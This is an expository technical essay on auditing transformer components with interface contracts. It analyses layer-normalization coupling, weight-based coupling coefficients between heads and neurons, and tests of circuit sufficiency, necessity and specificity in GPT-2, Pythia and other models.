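Normalization weakens the frame condition an auditor can read off a head's output matrix. GPT-2 normalizes the stream before every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that dividing by the standard deviation lets each component affect almost every later one, whatever direction it writes in.

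Suppose the stream has a mean of zero and a length of 10, and its component along some reader's direction is 2. Another head then writes a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to both the stream and that direction. The new length is

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 17.3^2} \approx 20.$$

The component along the reader's direction is still 2, but normalization now divides it by twice as much, so the reader receives half the signal. The same happens to every other reader at that position.

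Halving a signal can change what a component does. A neuron's bias stays the same, so a weaker signal may no longer cross its threshold. In a head, halving the query halves the attention scores. If two positions have scores of 4 and 0, the softmax gives the higher one 98 per cent of the attention, but with scores of 2 and 0 it gives 88 per cent. If the stream has also doubled in length at the higher-scoring position, the key there is halved too, so that position's score falls to 1 and its share to 73 per cent.

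Most writes are small compared with the stream. A write of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 10 reduces other signals by half a per cent. The coupling is nearly universal but usually weak, so an auditor mainly needs to find the cases where it is strong.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies one group of exceptions, called entropy neurons. These neurons sit in the last MLP and have unusually large output vectors, but they write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero. GPT-2 small has only about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions. The added length in these directions increases the divisor in the final normalization, which shrinks all the logits. The model becomes less confident, but its top prediction rarely changes.

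To separate this effect from a direct one, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalization respond and once holding its divisor constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, they found no significant difference between the two measurements. For six entropy neurons the difference was substantial, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. If an interface listed only the directions in which components read and write, these neurons would appear to have almost no influence on the output. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2.

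The error can be large for heads as well. Direct logit attribution, a common way to estimate a component's direct contribution to the output, treats the final divisor as constant. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates for the heads of GPT-2 small with the change in the logits when they subtracted a head's output from the final stream and normalized again. The two differed by 49 per cent of the average size of the effect. This test is harsher than the one on single neurons because it removes a head's whole output instead of replacing it with an average.

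The same researchers showed that a model can work without the division. They replaced the varying divisor with a fixed number, one normalization layer at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. For GPT-2 small, the final loss was 0.07 nats above that of a control model with the same amount of extra training. Direct logit attribution became exact, because the varying divisor it ignores was gone. But the modified models were noticeably overconfident, and in GPT-2 Medium the entropy neurons lost their effect. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, did not become more accurate, which suggests that its errors come from other nonlinearities.

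An auditor could remove one form of coupling with modest drawbacks, but the audit would then apply to the modified model. Baroni and colleagues tested only the GPT-2 family, whose largest member has 1.5 billion parameters.

### What a hardware bus has that the stream lacks

Components that share a channel can sometimes still be certified separately. The processor, memory and other devices in a computer often share a bus, a common set of wires, yet manufacturers can test and sell them separately because the bus has rules. An address selects the device that should respond to a message, arbitration determines which device may transmit when several need to, and a protocol fixes the timing and meaning of the bits. A device's datasheet can refer to these rules without describing every other device on the bus.

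Queries and keys give an attention head a form of addressing between positions, since the head selects which positions to copy from based on their content. But it cannot select which component's writes to copy from a position, because the residual stream has no addresses for components.

The stream also has no arbitration. All heads in a block write at the same time, and the stream adds up the results. But the blocks always run in the same order, so an auditor does not have to consider the same writes arriving in different orders, as they would for a bus or a program with several threads.

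Wang compares the stream to a wide radio band on which each component transmits and receives on its own frequencies. The comparison fits in that many directions, like many frequencies, can carry information at once. But radio depends on an authority that assigns the frequencies and publishes the list. In a transformer, the assignments come from training and overlap, and no list of them exists until a researcher reconstructs one.

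The missing protocol causes the most trouble for a contract. An auditor would like the contract to guarantee, for example, that a head's output contains the identity of the previous token. But the architecture does not determine which direction stands for which token, or whether any direction stands for a token at all. A direction gets its meaning only from the weights that write to it and read from it, so the auditor has to derive a dictionary of directions from the trained model to check the guarantee. That dictionary does not apply to a model retrained from a different random start, and further training of the same model may also make it outdated.

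Individual coordinates of the vector are slightly less arbitrary than the mathematics suggests. The Anthropic study *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* starts from the observation that some coordinates have special significance in trained models. It provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each coordinate, and rules out normalization and rounding errors as the source. An auditor can conclude from this that some coordinates are unusual, but not what any of them means.

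### A cut between two layers

An auditor can write down a complete interface at the boundary between two layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines a transformer layer as a function that takes one vector per token and returns one vector per token. If the auditor divides GPT-2 small after its sixth block, the first half can therefore affect the second only through these vectors. This includes effects through normalization, because the model computes each divisor from the residual stream.

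The basic assume-guarantee rule then applies, with a condition on these vectors as the second half's assumption. But the interface is large, with 768 numbers per token, or 786,432 for a text that fills GPT-2's context of 1,024 tokens. A limit on the length of each vector would be a short condition, but it would imply almost nothing about what the second half does. A useful condition would have to separate the vectors that the first half really produces from all others, in a space that has no labels and where features overlap. In the extreme, it would repeat the first half's whole computation.

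A cut between positions in the text gives another complete interface. The blogger nostalgebraist describes its rules in *information flow in transformers*. A later token can use information from an earlier one only through the earlier token's stored keys and values, and each layer can read only its own. In GPT-2 small, the keys and values across all layers total 18,432 numbers per token, 24 times as many as at the cut between layers.

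These restrictions exist so that training can process all positions of a text in parallel. They do not sort information by purpose, so a restricted channel is not necessarily modular. nostalgebraist warns that their resemblance to good programming, in which each function has access only to the data it needs, is misleading.

### A contract for one head

The head itself remains the narrower object, and a useful contract for it is possible if it combines different kinds of clauses. Wang identifies a head in the fifth block of GPT-2 small that attends to the previous token and supplies the model's induction heads. A contract for a head of this kind could read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

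- **Inputs:** English news text of at most 100 tokens.
- **Assumption:** unrelated writes change no attention score by more than 0.6, including any change through normalization.
- **Guarantee on attention:** at every position after the first, at least 90 per cent of the attention goes to the previous position.
- **Guarantee on the write:** the head's output stays within the 64-dimensional space of its output matrix, and its length never exceeds a bound $B$.

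The bound on the write is the firmest part. Normalization, which causes so much trouble elsewhere, is helpful here. As Baroni and colleagues note, it projects every stream vector onto a sphere. With the learned scale and shift folded into the neighbouring weights, that sphere has a radius of $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. Let $\hat{x}_j$ be the normalized vector at position $j$, and let $\sigma$ be the largest factor by which $W_O W_V$ can stretch any vector. The head's output is a weighted average of the vectors $W_O W_V \hat{x}_j$, and an average cannot be longer than the longest vector that enters it. Apart from a constant that depends on the biases, this gives

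$$B = 27.7\,\sigma.$$

For a particular reader with direction $u$, a sharper limit on the head's contribution is $27.7\,|W_V^{\top}W_O^{\top}u|$, again apart from a constant.

An auditor can compute both limits from the weights, and they hold for every input, including any an attacker designs. They would not hold in a model with a fixed divisor, where a larger stream vector produces a larger write. Removing normalization would therefore eliminate one coupling but make the head's guarantee depend on the size of all upstream writes.

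The guarantee on attention needs a safety margin. Suppose the auditor replaces the unrelated writes with their averages and finds that the previous position's score is always at least 8 above that of any other position. Interference of up to $\varepsilon$ per score can lower the highest score and raise the others, which reduces the margin to $8 - 2\varepsilon$. In a text of $n$ tokens, the attention on the previous position is then at least

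$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-(8-2\varepsilon)}}.$$

With $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the result is 0.90. With the same head and interference but 1,024 tokens, it would be only 0.47, because many small weights on other positions add up. The contract therefore has to include the length of the text.

The bounds on attention and on the length of the write together limit the error in what the head copies. At most a tenth of the attention goes to the wrong positions, and any two vectors in the average differ by at most $2B$. The output is therefore within $0.2B$ of $W_O W_V \hat{x}_{t-1}$, the vector that the head would write if it attended only to the previous position. A later component's contract can assume this bound. Since the guarantee specifies a vector, the auditor does not need to know what information that vector represents, and interpreting it is left to whoever interprets the final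 behaviour.

The score margin of 8 is a measurement, so it is evidence only about text like the sample, not about computer code or inputs from an attacker. If it holds in 3,000 independently chosen news texts, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one such text in a thousand. The auditor should also check the first token in particular, because it is likely to compete with the previous token for attention. Baroni and colleagues found that in about 55 per cent of the heads of an unmodified GPT-2 model, the first token receives at least 30 per cent of the attention.

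The limit of 0.6 on interference is the hardest clause to establish. A head in the fifth block has 48 heads and four MLP layers upstream. If the auditor wants a worst-case guarantee and divides the tolerance equally, each of these 52 components is allowed to change a score by little more than 0.01. Many of them may never come close to that limit, because they write in directions that the head hardly reads. The auditor can look for such components in the weights before running the model on any text.

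## Measuring which components can influence one another

An auditor certifying one head would have less to check if most other components had no significant connection to it. The forum post *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* gives a reason to hope that trained networks come close to this. It predicts that they consist of specialized modules that exchange messages in consistent formats, which researchers could learn to read.

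### The argument for internal interfaces

The post imagines a customer who can supply many kinds of material and an artist who can make many kinds of sculpture. To place an order, the customer has to send a message specifying one sculpture, and the artist has to reply with a message specifying the materials. This works only if each message always means the same thing. If there are too many sculptures to number individually, the messages will have parts, such as the number of figures and the expression on each face, and those parts need fixed meanings too.

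According to the post, the same pressure pushes modules in a neural network that have to work together toward shared formats. A researcher who decoded one format could read every message written in it. Editing a message should also have few side effects, because the channel exists only for two modules to communicate. Such formats would give an auditor the protocol that the residual stream lacks. But the post suggests that they won't appear everywhere, because a model's many learned heuristics probably each read its stored knowledge in their own way.

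A commenter who spent five years reading the source code of the MySQL database doubts the premise. One MySQL function has more than 1,500 lines, refers to hundreds of variables and runs in the inner loop of almost every query. It probably works correctly, but 20 years of optimization have left it without clear internal boundaries. The commenter argues that optimization uses the easiest hack available, usually reusing an existing variable, and that training would likewise connect a neuron to any other neuron with useful information unless the architecture prevented it.

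One reply is that 1,500 lines are a small part of the whole program, which therefore looks modular on a larger scale. Comments in the code also divide the function into five phases, and each condition tests only a handful of the hundreds of variables. According to the same reply, though, nobody has a good definition of how to identify such natural submodules in a program.

Both commenters can be right. The five phases help a programmer understand the function, but nobody could certify the third phase alone while the others can change the variables it uses. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that a transformer's architecture lets any component influence any later one. The useful question is therefore which of these connections training has made strong, and researchers can measure that from the weights.

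### The coupling coefficient

Elhage and colleagues introduced a score for how closely one head's writes line up with another's reads. Wang extends it to all kinds of components and calls it the coupling coefficient. If $W$ is the writer's matrix and $R$ the reader's, it is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product $RW$ describes what the reader picks up from the writer, and the division keeps $C$ between 0 and 1. For a neuron, $R$ and $W$ are simply its input and output vectors. A pair of heads has three coefficients, because the earlier head's write can enter the later head's queries, keys or values.

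In the three-dimensional example, a head wrote $(0, 3, 0)$ and a neuron read along $(0, 1, -1)$. If the head can write only in that direction, then

$$C = \frac{3}{3 \times \sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71.$$

A head that could write only along $(0, 3, 3)$ would have a coefficient of zero. When each side has a single direction, $C$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions.

If one side's directions are random, $C^2$ averages exactly $1/d$ in a stream of $d$ dimensions. This is because the squared cosines between a unit vector and the $d$ axes add up to one, so for a random direction each averages $1/d$. The head and neuron above have $C^2 = 0.5$, only moderately above the chance level of 1/3 for three dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the chance level is 1/768, or a $C$ of about 0.036.

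When the matrices have several directions, $C^2$ is an average of the squared cosines between the writer's directions and the reader's, weighted by how strongly each matrix uses each direction. Suppose a writer uses the first and second axes equally, and a reader uses the second and third equally. One of the four pairings matches, so $C^2 = 1/4$. If each puts 90 per cent of its squared strength on the shared axis, $C^2$ rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, although the two still share only that axis.

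The coefficient thus measures selective alignment, which is not quite the measure needed for a contract. A reader and a writer that both use all 768 dimensions equally have a coefficient exactly at chance, even though the reader receives everything the writer sends. Only $C = 0$ rules out direct influence, and even then the writer can affect the reader indirectly, through normalization or a third component.

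The coefficient also leaves out the size of the weights. For a head in GPT-2 small and a reader with input vector $u$, the worst-case limit on the head's contribution was $27.7\,|W_V^{\top}W_O^{\top}u|$. This equals $27.7\,C\,\|R\|\,\|W\|$, so an auditor can recover the limit from $C$ by multiplying the weight sizes back in. A weakly coupled head with large weights may use more of a reader's tolerance than a strongly coupled head with small weights.

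### Channels of one or two dimensions

Early attempts to apply the score to whole heads in larger models gave noisy results. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) examined heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. The task was to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A mover head copies a name to the output, and four inhibition heads reduce its attention to the repeated name. Pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

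The signal became clearer when Merullo and colleagues split each head into 64 parts, each writing along a single direction. They used the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of such parts, ordered by strength. In one inhibition head, a single part coupled with the mover head five standard deviations more strongly than the head's average part.

They then checked that these parts matter when the model runs by measuring the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the other name. In three of the four inhibition heads, deleting the best-coupled part lowered this difference, typically by 7 to 14 per cent. Keeping only the best-coupled part of every inhibition head reduced the average difference from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the direction in which each head writes most strongly reduced it to 0.04. The channel is therefore not simply the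 head's main output.

The message has a consistent format, as the forum post predicted. Scaling one of these parts up or down made the mover head avoid either the first or the second name, whatever the names were. The channel carries a name's position in the sentence but not the name itself. A second type of connection, from a head that detects repeated words to the values of the inhibition heads, used two dimensions. But the method doesn't cover every important link, since it found no such narrow channel from a previous-token head to the keys of an induction head.

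Narrow channels can also run out of capacity. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a shopping list, repeated it in a different order with one item missing, and asked for that item. They varied the output of each of three inhibition heads along one direction, and found that different regions of the resulting three-dimensional space made the mover head attend to different items. At around nine or ten items, the regions became small and fragmented. Setting the heads' outputs to the right region raised the model's accuracy on three-item lists from 64 to 86 per cent. With eight items, the intervention gave about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. A contract for this channel would need to limit the length of the list.

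The weights also suggested that four more heads write to the mover head, none of which earlier work had connected to it. One of them seems to mark words that would fit the current context. Deleting the part of that head most strongly coupled to the mover head changed the attention difference on the name task by less than 0.01, but artificially scaling the same part did shift the mover head's attention. An auditor who listed only the connections active in the name task would therefore have missed one that can affect the mover head.

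### A map of the whole model

Wang computed the coefficient for every eligible pair of components, including neurons and the embedding and unembedding matrices, in seven models ranging from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has about 633 million connections to score, and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion. Scoring Pythia-6.9B took 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card, so the computation is practical for models of this size.

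Wang compared the $C^2$ of each pair of heads with its distribution under random rotation. The table gives the percentage of pairs at least two standard deviations above chance and the percentage at least two below.

| Model | Into keys: above / below | Into queries: above / below | Into values: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
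| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

Averaged over the three routes, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs in each model have coupling strengths far from chance. Wang calls a pair "avoidant" if its coupling is below chance, meaning that one head's writes are closer to right angles with the other's reads than random directions would be. In two Pythia models with public training checkpoints, strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps, and avoidance appeared only later.

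Avoidance helps a contract audit, and it is most common on the route into the values. Training seems to provide some of the separation that the architecture does not, although coefficients below chance are rarely zero. But on the routes into keys and queries, half or more of the pairs in the table's trained models are coupled more strongly than chance.

Most pairs of neurons have coefficients close to what chance would produce, but far too many have larger ones for chance to explain. Of GPT-2 small's 623 million neuron pairs, 140,927 have a coefficient above 0.2, whereas random directions would give about 14. The coefficient is at least 0.5 in 2,066 pairs. On ordinary text, the activations in such pairs have a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

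Nearly half of the connections between heads are significantly above chance, too many for a readable map, so Wang used a stricter test. It compares each connection with others of the same type that span the same number of blocks. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate connections between heads pass this test, with an expected share of false discoveries of at most 5 per cent.

The selected connections often skip many blocks. Their median distance is five blocks, compared with four for all eligible pairs. Of the pairs in neighbouring blocks, 6 per cent have a selected connection, compared with 11 to 14 per cent of pairs at least seven blocks apart. An auditor therefore cannot limit the search to a head's immediate neighbours. The selection is also an incomplete interface, because it keeps only the connections that stand out among trained ones and leaves out thousands that are well above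 chance.

The shortened list is still long. In GPT-2 small, 133 of the 144 heads belong to one connected network with 717 linked pairs, so each has about 11 partners on average. In Pythia-6.9B, Wang's test keeps 115,793 of about 1.5 million candidates, or more than 200 connections per head. That is about 8 per cent of the candidates, twice the share in GPT-2 small.

The ranking also depends on the measure of overlap. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the coefficient gives most weight to a few strong directions and can change when researchers simplify the weights before analysing them. Their alternative ignores strength and measures how much the two heads' 64-dimensional spaces overlap. By this measure, even two random spaces overlap by the equivalent of $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ dimensions.

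The two measures agree well over all head pairs in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent of either measure, the correlation nearly disappears or turns slightly negative. The alternative was better at picking out heads from the known name-completion circuit. But it ignores strength, which is also a drawback for an audit, because a strong write in one shared direction can matter more than weak writes in twenty.

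### Ablating a group of heads

Heads that connect mainly with one another might serve as a larger unit for a contract. A standard clustering algorithm divided Wang's network for GPT-2 small into five groups of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of the model's 12 blocks. The division is fairly loose, with a modularity (the share of connections inside groups minus the share expected by chance) of 0.28. If all heads had similar numbers of connections, about a fifth of connections would fall inside groups by chance, so roughly half run between groups.

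One group of 30 heads, which Wang found using only the weights, contained all five of the model's known induction heads. To test the group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, which a model can predict by copying the first block. GPT-2 small's prediction loss falls from 12.6 nats on the first block to 0.2 on the second, and this drop measures its ability to copy. Wang then replaced the outputs of various sets of heads with their averages.

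| Heads ablated | Number | Copying ability destroyed | Added loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| Other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 0.21 |
| Group without induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 0.31 |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 |

Ablating 30 random heads, matched by block, destroyed a median of 1.9 per cent of copying. The group therefore contains most of what copying needs, including heads that look unimportant alone. Ablating the previous-token head destroyed 1.9 per cent and ablating the 24 others destroyed 13.5 per cent, but ablating them all together destroyed 72.9 per cent, which suggests that they can partly replace one another. An auditor who ablated heads one at a time would badly underestimate their importance.

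Removing the group also adds half a nat to the loss on ordinary text, so it isn't a dedicated copying module. Copying also depends partly on neurons outside the group. Ablating the 1,000 neurons that couple most strongly with the induction heads destroyed 19.5 per cent of the copying ability, while ablating the top 100 destroyed less than 1 per cent. That support consists of many small contributions, which are the hardest kind to cover with individual contracts.

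In larger models, the groups become less useful as units. The group in GPT-2 Medium has 47 of 384 heads, and ablating it destroyed 93.4 per cent of copying, while the five strongest induction heads accounted for only 4.7 per cent. In Pythia-2.8B, the corresponding group has 443 of 1,024 heads. Ablating it destroyed 97.1 per cent of copying, while ablating equally many heads from outside the group destroyed 2.9 per cent. Group membership therefore still helps identify the heads that copying depends on, but a group with over two fifths of the model's heads is not a narrow component. In GPT-Neo, a small model similar to GPT-2, random ablations were nearly as destructive as the targeted one, and Wang does not count that result as evidence.

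### Two directions that much of the model shares

Wang also looked for directions in the stream that many components use. Wang added up the couplings of all heads and of the embedding and unembedding matrices, and took the ten directions with the highest totals. Copying repeated text depends on position, so Wang selected the two of these that carry the most information about a token's position compared with information about its identity. Wang then removed both directions from the stream before every block and before the unembedding.

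Removing the two directions destroyed 82 to 96 per cent of the copying ability in six models. In Pythia-6.9B, where they make up 0.05 per cent of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, the loss was 89.5 per cent. Removing two random directions destroyed at most 3 per cent in any of the six models.

The intervention also badly damaged ordinary text prediction. The loss rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models. In GPT-2 small, the rise was 1.6 nats, which means the probability of the correct next token typically fell to a fifth of its former value. In Pythia-6.9B, the rise was 8.6 nats, and the probability typically fell by a factor of more than 5,000. Uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8 nats, so Pythia-6.9B can have kept little of its ability to predict text.

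In the GPT-2 models, removing Wang's directions was at least more selective than removing the two directions along which the stream varies most. Removing those two destroyed 87.4 per cent of copying in GPT-2 small but added 7.0 nats to the loss on ordinary text. The advantage disappears in the Pythia models, where removing Wang's directions raised the loss on ordinary text more than removing the two highest-variance directions did.

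These directions behave like the shared variables in the MySQL function. A large part of the model seems to depend on them, so a contract that assumed they were undisturbed would concern far more than the copying circuit. The inhibition channel is closer to the post's prediction, because editing it changes attention in a specific way. But Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads are also active in ordinary text, especially in lists, so an interface with a clear format can still serve many behaviours.

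### Possible influence and actual traffic

Wang stresses that the map shows only which components could influence one another. A head may couple strongly with a later one but rarely write anything in the relevant direction, so researchers have to run the model to find the signals that heads do exchange. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, did this for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. They split the attention matrices into single-direction parts, much as Merullo and colleagues had done, and found that the signals behind the heads' attention usually involve only a few of those parts.

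Weak couplings can mislead an auditor too. Yamagiwa and colleagues found little overlap between some heads that experiments on the name task had connected. For example, the outputs of induction heads overlapped little with the keys of an inhibition head. A small overlap may be enough if the first component writes a large output, and information can also pass through a third component. An auditor therefore can't rule out a component just because its coefficient is near chance.

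The Pythia models and many other current models encode position by rotating queries and keys relative to each other, by an amount that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Wang's coefficient uses the product of the query and key matrices without this rotation, so for these models that product is exact only when a token attends to itself. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that many recent models also share key and value matrices among several heads, which makes those heads' scores identical on some routes.

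The weights are still the right place to start for the previous-token head in the fifth block. An auditor could use the couplings and the sizes of the weights to divide the head's tolerance of 0.6 per attention score unequally among the 52 upstream components. Ten strong writers might get 0.04 each, and the other 42 would share the remaining 0.2, or about 0.005 each. The auditor would have to prove each of these limits from the weights to give a worst-case guarantee, but could rely on measured traffic for a statistical one.

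## Testing whether a localized circuit is also a separate one

An auditor can also start from a behaviour instead of a single head. If a few components produce the behaviour, they might form a circuit small enough for one contract. The circuit must then be separate as well as localized. It is localized if researchers have found the responsible components and there are few of them. It is separate if the rest of the model disturbs it or depends on it only through channels that the contract lists.

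Once researchers have found a circuit, they can put it through four tests.

| Test | Procedure | What a pass shows | Bearing on separateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | ablate everything outside the circuit | the circuit can produce the behaviour in fixed surroundings | weak, because the surroundings cannot vary |
| Necessity | ablate the circuit | the rest of the model cannot produce the behaviour alone | indirect |
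| Consistency | find the circuit again on each input | the same components do the work each time | none, but a contract needs it |
| Specificity | ablate the circuit and measure other tasks | other tasks do not depend on the circuit | direct |

### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example of localization is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for a name-completion task called indirect-object identification. In this task, a sentence mentions Mary once and John twice, and the right answer is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. The average difference between the two logits is 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

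The circuit was traced backwards from the output with path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a component's output for every later component. Path patching changes a head's output only for chosen later components, and holds all other heads at their original values until the change reaches those components. This separates the head's direct effect on them from its effects through other heads.

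The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before and signal this to the inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads towards the other name. The circuit contains 18 per cent of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues also count each head separately at each position in the text, and by that count the circuit is only 1.1 per cent of the total.

The circuit's algorithm looks for the repeated name, so it should fail if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary before the final one. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John. A contract for the circuit should therefore assume that only one name is repeated. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

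The circuit is less useful as an interface because it leaves out the MLPs. The model could still do the task after losing any single MLP layer except the first, but it failed after losing all the later MLP layers together. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLP layers that the circuit does not list.

### Sufficiency in fixed surroundings

To test sufficiency, Wang and colleagues kept the circuit's heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences containing three different names. Those averages carry no information about which name is repeated. The circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

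The sufficiency test provides little evidence about interference, because the other 118 heads write constants during the test. In a normal run, they write different vectors on different inputs, and a contract's assumption has to limit the effect of those changes. The model does the task well with all its heads running, so their interference is evidently tolerable on these sentences, but that is evidence about only one narrow kind of text.

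The constants can also help the circuit. Wang and colleagues computed a separate average for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information. The circuit therefore still received this information from the ablated heads, and a complete interface would have to list it as an input.

Other choices affect what the test can show. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps 67 heads and the late MLPs, and ablates the other heads only at the final position. Every earlier position runs normally, so the test covers only the last stage of the computation. The paper also reports that the choice of replacement value matters a great deal.

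*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes tests of connections from tests of whole components. In a test of connections, one reader can receive a head's normal output while another receives that head's output from an altered prompt. This never happens in a real forward pass, because all readers of the stream at a given point receive the same sum. A circuit that passes only this kind of test may depend on a separation between readers that the residual stream does not provide.

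### Necessity and hidden alternatives

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the main mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. Barez and colleagues name such redundant pathways as one reason circuits rarely pass strict tests of both necessity and sufficiency. In the simplest case, a model has two identical circuits and needs only one, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

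Researchers often measure the two properties on a common scale. Let $m(M)$ be the performance of the full model, $m(C)$ that of the circuit alone, and $m(\varnothing)$ the performance with everything ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

and uses the same formula for completeness, but with the model minus the circuit in place of $C$. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the circuit alone 2.9, the rest of the model alone 2.0, and the fully ablated model 0.5. Faithfulness is then 0.8 and completeness 0.5, so the circuit can do most of the job, but the rest can do half of it without the circuit.

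Wang and colleagues used a stricter test of completeness. They removed a set of heads $K$ from both the isolated circuit and the full model, and compared the remaining logit differences:

$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|.$$

This test comes closer than the others to measuring the influence of the heads outside the circuit, because it removes a set of heads from the circuit and compares the results with the outside heads fixed and with them running. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, too many to check. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst case found a difference of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. When certain heads are missing, the heads outside the circuit can therefore account for nearly the whole signal.

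A simpler circuit, without the heads that take over or those that work against the answer, passed the sufficiency test about as well as the full one. Sufficiency tests therefore do not identify a unique set of components, and neither do strict tests of minimality. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that a circuit is not necessarily the smallest that works, even if no subset of its components can be removed without breaking the circuit.

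### Circuits that recur but serve every task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests consistency and specificity on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. It uses five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

Patching every component separately would have been slow, so the researchers used two approximations, EAP-IG and RelP. Both multiply the change in a component's output between a normal and an altered prompt by how sensitive the answer is to that output. EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. RelP calculates it with a simplified backward pass that treats attention weights and normalization factors as constants.

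For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers took the highest-scoring 10 per cent of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. The researchers did this once with heads and whole MLP layers as the components, and once with single neurons. They then set the outputs of a task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

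| Measure | Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse: median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap: accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating another task's (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

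Circuits of heads and MLP layers recur from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across examples. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

Part of the result for heads and MLP layers comes from the way the study chose circuits. Under EAP-IG, the circuits in the two Gemma models were almost entirely MLP layers. Those models have only 26 MLP layers, and each example's circuit could include at most 24 components, so circuits for different tasks could hardly differ. But in the Llama and Qwen models, heads made up at least half of each task's circuit, and the average gap was still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. Under RelP, the Gemma models had gaps of about 13 points and the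 other three had gaps near zero.

A small gap can also mean that the ablation ruined the model for every task. This distinction matters little for a contract, because a frame condition limits the absolute damage to other tasks. Even the neuron circuits fail that requirement. In the base Gemma model, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removed 55 to 100 per cent of accuracy on addition and the three multiple-choice tasks, and ablating another task's circuit still removed 26 to 31 per cent. The group of 30 heads that GPT-2 small needs for copying also fails, because removing it harmed ordinary text prediction.

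Consistent components can also be irrelevant to the answer. The researchers repeated the tests on the base Gemma model using features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the stream as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. On the indirect-object task, ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name vary by example.

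The list of components also depends heavily on the method that produced it. The study measures the overlap of two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits from EAP-IG for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. If the circuits are equal in size, they share about 37 per cent of their components in the first case and 72 per cent in the second. Switching from EAP-IG to RelP would therefore change an auditor's list more than keeping EAP-IG and switching tasks.

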